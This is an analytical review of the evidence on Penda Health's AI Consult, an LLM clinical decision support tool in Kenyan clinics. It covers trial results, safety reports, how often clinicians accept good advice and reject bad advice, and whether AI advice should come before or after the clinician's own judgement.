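Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 of the trial's records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. All three results were clearly statistically significant. They agree with the 2025 study and come from different raters, whom OpenAI did not choose.

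The tool made little difference on the trial's more specific measures of care. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without. Correct antibiotic use was no more common with the tool (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), but this comparison included only 315 patients and could have missed a useful improvement. Only 59 patients received antimalarials, so the result for incorrect prescribing is too uncertain to interpret.

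Small numbers are a weaker explanation for the hypertension result. Clinicians with the tool made a new diagnosis in 4.7% of 2,799 adults, compared with 5.5% of 2,783 for clinicians without it (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.08). If the tool were catching many missed cases of high blood pressure, the rate with the tool would probably be higher. Malnutrition diagnoses in young children were also about equally common in the two groups.

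Clinicians with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% against 54%), the only significant difference among these measures. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* suggests that the tool may have identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. With this many measures and no correction for multiple tests, the difference could also be due to chance.

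### Had the trial's clinicians used the tool before?

Many clinicians in the trial's control group had almost certainly received continuous advice during the first study. PATH (2025) announced the trial on 11 March, while the first study was still running, and the trial enrolled its first patients four days after that study ended. The first study included 106 clinicians and the trial 103, in a network that employs just over 100 clinical officers. If the trial's random assignment was independent of the earlier one, about half of its control group would already have had up to eleven weeks of continuous advice.

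Many had probably also used the on-request version in 2024. The trial's report does not discuss earlier use of either version.

The trial compares clinicians who currently have the tool with clinicians who do not, and many in both groups had probably used it before. If clinicians in the control group had learned from the tool and kept the habits, the trial would underestimate its benefit compared with never having had it. If they had come to rely on it and did worse when Penda switched it off, the trial would overestimate the benefit.

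The two groups also worked side by side and could pick up ideas from each other. One clinician surveyed in the 2025 study had noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI". During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. Both would tend to make the groups more alike.

### Why better decisions may not show up in outcomes

Most primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many of the conditions are self-limiting. A child with a cold, for example, recovers with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes very little.

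The 2025 results imply about 55 fewer diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in fifty of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about one failure per 1,000 visits. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000 visits. Better diagnosis alone would produce that fall only if nearly one in five of the avoided errors would have caused a failure.

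Halving treatment failure was therefore an optimistic target. The researchers partly attribute the trial's lack of precision to fewer failures than expected, but when they planned the trial, they correctly assumed a 2.0% failure rate in the control group and overestimated the effect.

Bilal Mateen of PATH, who co-wrote the study, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He was probably referring to serious events such as hospitalisation and death, for which the trial's report gives a similar figure of more than 100,000. Treatment failure is more common, so fewer patients would be needed. A rough calculation, using the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering, suggests that about 40,000 would be enough to detect a reduction as large as its adjusted estimate. Penda sees that many patients in less than two months, so the main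 difficulty is the cost of obtaining consent and following everyone up.

A larger trial with the same outcome measure could still miss some benefits. Fourteen days is too short to see the results of treating high blood pressure or finding the cause of anaemia. The researchers also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or referral on arrival, for whom an error can be most dangerous. Uptake was also incomplete, as clinicians did not follow the advice at all in 23% of the red alerts that the trial's panel audited.

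Some outcome measures may make good care look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who got the drugs they wanted were more satisfied, whether or not they needed them. If so, a tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

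These are good reasons not to treat the trial as proof that the tool is useless, but they also make it hard to disprove the claim that the tool benefits patients. Nor do they explain why prescribing and the diagnosis of hypertension, both of which the trial measured directly, did not improve.

### A comparison with physicians who saw the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-rated notes mean better care. They worked with 21 community health extension workers at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and normally work under a nurse or physician. For each of 660 patients, the worker wrote a care plan, received an LLM's feedback on it and could then revise it. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, the model was o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

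A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which one was written after the feedback. A software error had fixed the order of the two versions in the first weeks, so the ratings come from the later visits. This design has an advantage over both Penda studies because the physician judging the plan had seen the patient and could notice a problem that the worker never recorded.

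The workers liked the feedback and reported that it helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. The physicians saw much less improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, a change indistinguishable from zero. Missing medications fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests the physicians considered not useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

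Laboratory results, which do not depend on a physician's opinion, were mixed. After the feedback, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the records of 59 patients to academic physicians who had not seen the patients. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had seen the same patients found a reduction of only 3.6 points, again indistinguishable from zero. A study that relied on the reviewers alone would have reported a substantial improvement.

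The reviewers may have been right. They had more training than the clinic physicians, and most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the reviewers saw more value in the extra care the model recommended. The 59 patients were also not a random sample, because Abaluck and colleagues selected cases with serious errors or large changes in the ratings.

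The Nigerian results do not transfer directly to Penda. The workers had a narrower role than clinical officers, received feedback only once per visit and knew that a physician would treat the patient. The model was also different, and both models are now outdated. But both Penda studies relied on physicians who saw only the record, and in Kano, reviewing the record gave much more favourable results than examining the patient. Penda's ratings therefore probably overstate the improvement in care somewhat. Repeating the Kano design at Penda with a current model would help to show by how much.

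There is little other evidence from routine care so far. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial comparing LLM-assisted care with usual care, but specialist decisions about complex heart disease differ greatly from a background check on every clinic visit. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record 800 consultations with community health workers in Rwanda and compare both the workers' decisions and a model's with those of an expert panel. This design can show whether a model's advice would be good, but not what happens when a worker receives it.

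### Time and money

In the 2025 study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to each patient with the tool, compared with 13.0 minutes without it. For a clinician seeing patients back to back, that is roughly one patient fewer per hour. The extra time was mostly in visits with many calls to the model, where the tool also reduced treatment errors most. Clinicians probably spent that time dealing with the advice, so some of the benefit may depend on having time to spare.

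The later trial found a median visit length of 11 minutes in both groups, with a difference of at most about a minute. Clinicians may have become faster with practice, or felt less pressure to respond to every alert. The studies may also have measured time differently, since even visits without the tool were two minutes shorter in the trial than in the earlier study. It is therefore uncertain how much time the tool adds, and a clinic with long queues would need to measure the effect on its own visits. Patient satisfaction was the same in both groups of the trial.

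Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), which is more than the model's cost of about $0.04 per patient. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the saving may come from cheaper antibiotics, since prescribing rates for fever were similar. The $0.04 also excludes software development, training and any extra clinician time. If visits did take three minutes longer, the added staff time could easily cost more than the model.

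### The patient safety reports

Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report about actual or potential harm. Korom and colleagues describe 12 reports from the 2025 study, five about patients in the group without the tool and seven about patients in the group with it. There are too few reports to compare the groups, but individual cases show how the tool can fail to help.

For the group without the tool, the software ran in shadow mode, logging alerts that clinicians could not see. In three of the five cases, it had logged red alerts that might have prevented the problem. One case involved a missed investigation of anaemia and another an unsafe prescription for a newborn. The third patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died. The model had returned several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

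The other death was in the group with the tool. An infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation, and the model returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The visit was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts. In two more cases in this group, the clinician either missed or did not follow advice that would probably have reduced the harm.

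The model missed the problem in three cases: a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for the stomach infection *Helicobacter pylori*. In the other three cases, two without the tool and one with it, the record lacked the necessary information or the patient left before care was complete.

Korom and colleagues conclude that correct use of the tool might have prevented harm in half of the cases, including both deaths. This is plausible, especially for the infant, because the recommended action was specific and urgent. But the reviewers knew what had happened to each patient, which makes a warning look more decisive than it would have during the visit. Red alerts were also common. In the group without the tool, the model's first response was red in at least one category in 45% to 50% of visits, so about two of the five cases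 would be expected to have a red alert even if alerts were unrelated to harm. The alerts in these cases do seem to have identified the right problem, which matters more than whether they were red.

None of the reports described advice that created a new danger. In the trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, and an independent review attributed none of these events to the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* states in its abstract that LLM assistance "was safe", but warns in its discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

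Safety reports are also a poor way to find bad advice, because someone has to notice a problem and connect it with the visit. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 1,469 records from the on-request version and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. That version gave longer replies, so the rate may differ for continuous advice. But even at a tenth of that rate, about 160 of the 20,589 visits with the tool in the 2025 study would have included harmful recommendations, and the safety reports identified none.

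## Do clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice?

AI Consult's advice affects patients only if clinicians act on it, so its value depends on appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The available studies suggest that clinicians lose more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, mainly because good advice is much more common. But they follow bad advice often enough that their right to override it is not a reliable safeguard.

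### Two rates and a formula

An override rate is a poor measure of judgement, because a clinician who rejects half of the advice may have rejected the right half or the wrong half. Two other rates are more useful. They cover only the decisions in which the advice could change whether the clinician is right:

- The adoption rate is how often a clinician who is wrong switches to the model's answer when the model is right.
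- The resistance rate is how often a clinician who is right keeps that answer when the model is wrong.

The adoption rate (the share of good advice clinicians accept) and the resistance rate (the share of bad advice they reject) should ideally both be 100%, and they need to be read together. A clinician who always follows the model has 100% adoption but 0% resistance, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. If clinicians accepted advice at random, the two rates would add up to about 100%, so a higher total suggests they can tell good advice from bad.

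The effect on accuracy also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Let M be the share of all decisions in which only the model is right, and C the share in which only the clinician is right. With an adoption rate a and a resistance rate r:

Change in accuracy = (M × a) − (C × (1 − r))

M × a is the share of decisions in which the clinician corrects an error, and C × (1 − r) is the share in which the clinician gives up a correct answer. The formula assumes that clinicians keep their answer when the model agrees with it, and that they never reach the right answer when their first answer and the model's advice are both wrong.

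The same response to advice can make one clinician more accurate and another less accurate. Suppose two clinicians each accept 60% of good advice and reject 60% of bad advice. Without advice, the first would be wrong when the model is right in 20% of decisions (M) and right when the model is wrong in 5% (C). The advice corrects errors in 12% of decisions and introduces them in 2%, so accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. The second, a specialist who knows more than the model, might have M at 4% and C at 12%. The advice then corrects errors in 2.4% of decisions and introduces them in 4.8%, so accuracy falls by 2.4 points.

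### A test with 46 physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians accepted good advice and how often they rejected bad advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each received 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. The physician then rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and made a final choice. Nobody told the physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

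Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 errors and lost 23 correct answers, a net gain of 87 answers, or 11.8 points. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The figures that Chanda and colleagues publish also imply how often the physicians and CORA disagreed:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
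| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions in which only CORA was right, an adoption rate of 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 in which only they were right, a resistance rate of 64.6%. They showed some judgement, because they followed CORA more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but they still gave in to wrong advice about a third of the time.

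With these figures, the formula gives a gain of 12.6 points, slightly more than the 11.8 that Chanda and colleagues observed. The difference arises because the resistance rate accounts for only 17 of the 23 lost answers. In the other six, the physician and CORA had both chosen the right answer, and the physician then switched to a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues do not explain these cases. The physicians may have come to doubt their answer while reading the passages, or clicked the wrong option. Six cases make little difference here, but they show that asking physicians to reconsider can lead them to abandon correct answers even when the advice is good.

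The physicians rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer for its wrong one 17 times. Excessive scepticism therefore lowered their score more than false reliance, which the paper's title emphasises. Without either kind of error, they would have scored 94%.

### When a citation looks convincing

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

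| | Citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (CORA right) | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance rate (CORA wrong) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the claim. Physicians may have partly relied on the citation instead of using it to check the answer.

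The physicians' trust in these answers was reasonable. Among the disagreements in which one side was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. When no citation seemed supportive, CORA was still right twice as often as the physician (50 times against 25), but the physicians adopted its answer only a third of the time. Because trusting supported answers works well on average, it is hard to notice when it fails.

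The 34.8% figure is imprecise because it rests on 23 decisions (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%). Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged the cited passage more generously because the answer had already persuaded them. In that case, the citation would not have caused their trust in the answer.

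AI Consult gives a colour and a short reason instead of citations. Chanda and colleagues expect similar problems with other cues, such as confidence scores, and a red pop-up is a strong cue. The colour could well raise the adoption rate and lower the resistance rate. To find out, Penda would have to compare clinicians' responses to the same advice with and without it.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

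Wrong advice is rare enough that researchers often have to create it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the advice.

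Physicians averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

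The paper attributes this drop to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. The physicians with flawed advice may have done worse partly because it misled them and partly because they did not get the help that the other group received. Only the first effect is automation bias, and the trial cannot separate the two. The trial is still good evidence that a 20-hour course is not enough to make physicians immune to bad advice.

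Experience seems to help clinicians somewhat in rejecting bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These effects are very large, but the experiment's design encouraged the radiologists to trust the suggestions. The first ten were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

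*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a Spanish study, is the closest experiment to continuous advice. It tested a system that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses while the physician and patient talk. Thirteen family physicians held 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients, some with the system and some without. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. Consultations took about 11% longer with the system. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it. The physicians could not use any reference material in either condition, which probably made the system look more useful.

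When physicians could see the system's advice and its main suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When the system ran in the background, hidden from physicians, their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time. The advice therefore explains at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). A difficult case can lead a physician and a model to the same wrong diagnosis, so agreement with bad advice is not necessarily automation bias.

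None of these experiments involved clinical officers or real patients. Clinical officers have less training than the physicians studied, so they could find bad advice harder to recognise. But a patient in the room provides information that a written case does not.

### On-request advice at Penda

Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits with on-request advice from July to September 2024. Their panel of Kenyan physicians also compared the clinicians' notes before and after the advice.

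Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 917 visits (62%), minor changes in 358 and major changes in 194. One major change involved a child with a cough and abdominal pain. The model pointed out the child's chronic soiling and suggested constipation as a possible cause. The clinician then examined the child further, added a diagnosis and prescribed laxatives, a change of diet and a toilet routine.

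The 62% includes many notes that needed no correction, so it does not measure how often clinicians ignored good advice. The panel found a safety concern in the initial notes of 547 visits. After the advice, clinicians fully removed the risk in 67 of these visits and partly removed it in 51. The abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but the detailed results do not. In another 362 visits, clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. When the model gave useful advice about an existing risk, clinicians therefore reduced that risk only about a quarter of the time.

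Of the 115 visits with harmful recommendations, the final notes fully reflected the harmful advice in 25 and partly reflected it in 42, a total of 58%. Clinicians acted on beneficial advice in 22% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues compare the two rates and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice.

The comparison suggesting that clinicians accept bad advice and reject good advice is probably misleading. When Agweyu and colleagues later checked the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored such advice would still have notes that matched it. Useful advice about an existing risk, however, requires the clinician to change something. Clinicians who rarely change their notes will therefore seem to accept the bad advice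 and reject the good, even if they barely read either.

For the same reason, the 58% cannot be used to calculate a resistance rate, which covers only cases where the clinician was initially right. But some of the harm came from clinicians following the model. In one visit, a harmful recommendation led the clinician to prescribe an antibiotic inappropriately. In another visit, however, the clinician rejected an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

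A system that is supposed to catch mistakes also fails when it endorses a clinician's mistake. The endorsement doesn't change the formula's result, since the clinician and the model are both wrong, but it may make the clinician less likely to reconsider or ask a colleague.

### The audit of red alerts

The later trial provides better evidence on continuous advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that a panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

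The trial's diagram of these cases shows where the disapproval came from:

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel judged it justified | Panel judged it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Most of the unjustified responses involved partial compliance. The panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 recommendations at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so in nearly all of these cases the clinician must have failed to follow acceptable advice fully. Physicians in the dermatology study likewise failed to follow good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

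The 71.6% figure may overstate how often clinicians were wrong. A red alert can contain several recommendations of unequal importance, and a clinician who gives a child oxygen but does not record a repeat measurement has followed the part that matters most. The panel also worked from the record, which may omit a good reason for departing from the advice, such as a patient refusing an injection or being unable to pay for a test. Finally, the physicians on the panel are no less open to automation bias than the clinicians they were judging. They had to read the model's advice to judge the response to it, which could have made the advice seem more obviously right than it did during the visit.

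Even so, the panel approved of only 18 of the 232 outright rejections. The rejections would reflect good judgement overall only if clinicians had valid, unrecorded reasons for many of the others. Some clinicians probably clicked through the pop-up because they were busy or no longer expected it to be useful.

The audit provides less information about bad advice. Clinicians rejected at most 18 of the 42 unsafe recommendations outright, assuming the panel considered every such rejection justified. They did not necessarily act on the other 24, because they may have followed some of them only partly and left out the unsafe part. But the result gives little support to the idea that clinicians reliably catch the model's mistakes.

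An audit of red alerts also leaves out the errors that the model missed. A clinician who gets a green tick for a wrong diagnosis has also received bad advice, so a full measure of reliance would have to include those visits. Penda could calculate this measure from a random sample of all visits, whatever colour the response was. The software already stores what the clinician had entered before each response, so the main cost would be paying physicians to judge whether the clinician or the model was right.

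### Would the model do better alone?

If clinicians often reject good advice and sometimes accept bad advice, giving them the final say may lower accuracy. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they write, having people correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

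"Worsen" here means worse than the model alone, not worse than the clinician alone. The two reliance rates can express this comparison as well:

Accuracy of the clinician with advice − accuracy of the model alone = (C × r) − (M × (1 − a))

C × r is the wrong advice the clinician catches, and M × (1 − a) is the good advice the clinician turns down. In the dermatology study, the physicians caught 31 wrong answers but turned down 61 right ones. They also lost six answers when CORA agreed with them, so they got 36 fewer answers right than CORA would have alone. CORA alone was 87.5% accurate, while the physicians using it were 82.6% accurate.

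With reliance rates like theirs, the clinician and model together outperform both the clinician alone and the model alone only if C is between about 0.55 and 1.8 times M. C equals M when the clinician and the model are equally accurate, so the two must be fairly close in accuracy. In the dermatology study, C was only 0.28 times M.

This fits the evidence that Emanuel and his co-authors cite. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One proposed reason is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among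 experts.

A 2024 trial with GPT-4 had already found a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without the model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

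Two of the essay's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the essay exempts radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

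### Microsoft's diagnostic results

Two months later, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results, published in *Science*, that strengthen the claim that AI is better at diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

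Microsoft had reported a similar gap in 2025, and Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had not been allowed to use textbooks or consult colleagues. The new study partly addresses this objection. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), says physicians without references scored 22%, so access to references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. Consulting colleagues might close more of it. In practice, specialists would see many of these patients, but the study did not include them.

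The gap is still 33 points on the emergency cases, which are more relevant to a clinic like Penda's because the journal's cases are famous for being hard. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of the improvement came from the underlying models rather than Microsoft's way of combining them. Penda could therefore get a much better adviser by replacing GPT-4o. M would rise and C would fall, so clinicians who kept their old habits would lose more accuracy by rejecting advice.

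But these results compare the system's accuracy with that of physicians working without it, so they don't show how physicians would respond to its advice. Microsoft has started a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be a better test.

### What the clinician may add

The American Medical Association published a framework in August 2026 that keeps physicians at the centre of care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, says "physicians have to be in the loop" and questions whether diagnosis alone amounts to practising medicine. Diagnosis can be only part of medicine and still be something AI does better, so his point does not refute the argument about accuracy, though there are stronger replies to it.

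Simulations leave out information that only the clinician has. In a written case, the physician and the model read the same text, but in a clinic the clinician can notice things missing from the record, such as the whoosh that Njeri heard. The model can also misread what the clinician writes. Agweyu and colleagues found that GPT-4o had expanded "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. C is therefore probably higher in a real clinic than in the experiments, which makes the clinician's final say more valuable. Better prompts and more complete records would reduce this advantage, but would not remove it as long as a person has to do the examination.

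Another reply is that a diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but the right treatment also depends on what the patient wants and can manage. A medically correct referral may be useless to someone who cannot afford the journey or take a day off work. If the clinician and patient agree on a second-best plan instead, a reviewer could count that as rejecting good advice. This is a reason to measure patients' preferences, but an AI system could ask about them too, so it supports human review only if clinicians are better at finding them out.

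*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* makes a related objection to the *JAMA* essay. Ranji argues that medicine has often adopted process measures that turned out not to improve patients' health, and that studies of AI mostly measure process. His example is the Penda trial, where the ratings improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall. This is a good reason to require trials that measure patients' health outcomes before letting AI work alone. It does not show that clinicians' review adds anything, since the trial had no group in which the model decided alone.

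Accountability is a reason to keep a clinician in charge even if decisions become somewhat less accurate. Patients need someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, and Axios reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unsettled. However, if the clinician signs off only so that the patient has someone to blame, the signature protects the clinic more than the patient.

The most important reply for safety is that accuracy treats all errors as equal. With the final say, the dermatologists caught 31 of CORA's wrong answers but rejected 67 right ones. Their final say would still be worthwhile if the errors they caught were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the errors they introduced or failed to correct. That is quite possible in medicine, where one wrong answer may lead to a useless cream and another to a missed melanoma. But clinicians would have to be good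 at catching the dangerous errors in particular, and the study did not measure harm.

Any one clinician will rarely see unsafe advice, even if it is common across a network. The trial's panel judged 11 of the 1,000 red alerts (1.1%) to be plainly unsafe and inappropriate. If 35% of Penda's 400,000 annual visits produced one red alert each, about 1,500 alerts a year would contain such advice. A newer model would probably give bad advice less often, but clinicians would then have less reason to expect it.

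## Does it matter whether the clinician or the model reasons first?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A clinician who reads the model's diagnosis before forming one may anchor on it, and a model that receives the clinician's diagnosis along with the notes can anchor on that. AI Consult mostly has the second problem. Its software calls the model when the clinician moves on from a part of the record, so the clinician has committed to a diagnosis before seeing advice about it. However, the message to the model includes that diagnosis.

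Over a whole visit, the order is less clear because advice about tests arrives before the clinician enters a diagnosis. If the advice recommends a urine test, the clinician may already be thinking of a urinary infection when they reach the diagnosis field. A clinician who expects a check could also enter a rough diagnosis and wait for the colour. Even so, this design requires more independent thought than a chat tool that a clinician can open before considering the case.

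### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders directly. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a custom-prompted GPT-4. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and could read its analysis before writing their own. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis and a comparison of it with their own, and kept or revised their answers.

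Physicians graded each answer without knowing its source, scoring the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. It also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference was not statistically significant. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions increases the difference to 92 seconds, which is statistically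 significant.

The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement may be due to looking at the case twice.

These results seem to favour showing the advice first, but perhaps only because the model was so much better than the physicians. The model alone scored 12 points more than the physicians did without it, and with a gap that large, anything that makes physicians defer to the model will raise their average. Showing the advice first probably makes them defer more, raising the adoption rate and lowering the resistance rate.

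Seeing the AI's suggestion first has a drawback when the suggestion is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with an AI suggestion that was wrong in about a fifth of cases. They randomly assigned each physician to answer before or after seeing the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion first made worse diagnoses than those who answered first.

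Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, adds that deference was particularly strong when an LLM's written explanation came first. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, which is a reason to worry about newly qualified clinical officers. The task was unusually hard, though. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so the findings may have little bearing on the coughs and fevers common in a Nairobi clinic.

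In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that one possible remedy is to make users state a diagnosis before the software shows its suggestion. This protects their ability to reason unaided. In Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first took one to one and a half minutes per case, but at Penda it should take almost no extra time because clinicians have to enter a diagnosis anyway.

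Having the clinician reason first also creates a record of what they decided alone. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the advice in 52 cases and fell in 12. The same comparison can't be made for the AI-first group. A clinic that always showed the advice first would have no direct way to tell from its records whether clinicians were rejecting the right advice.

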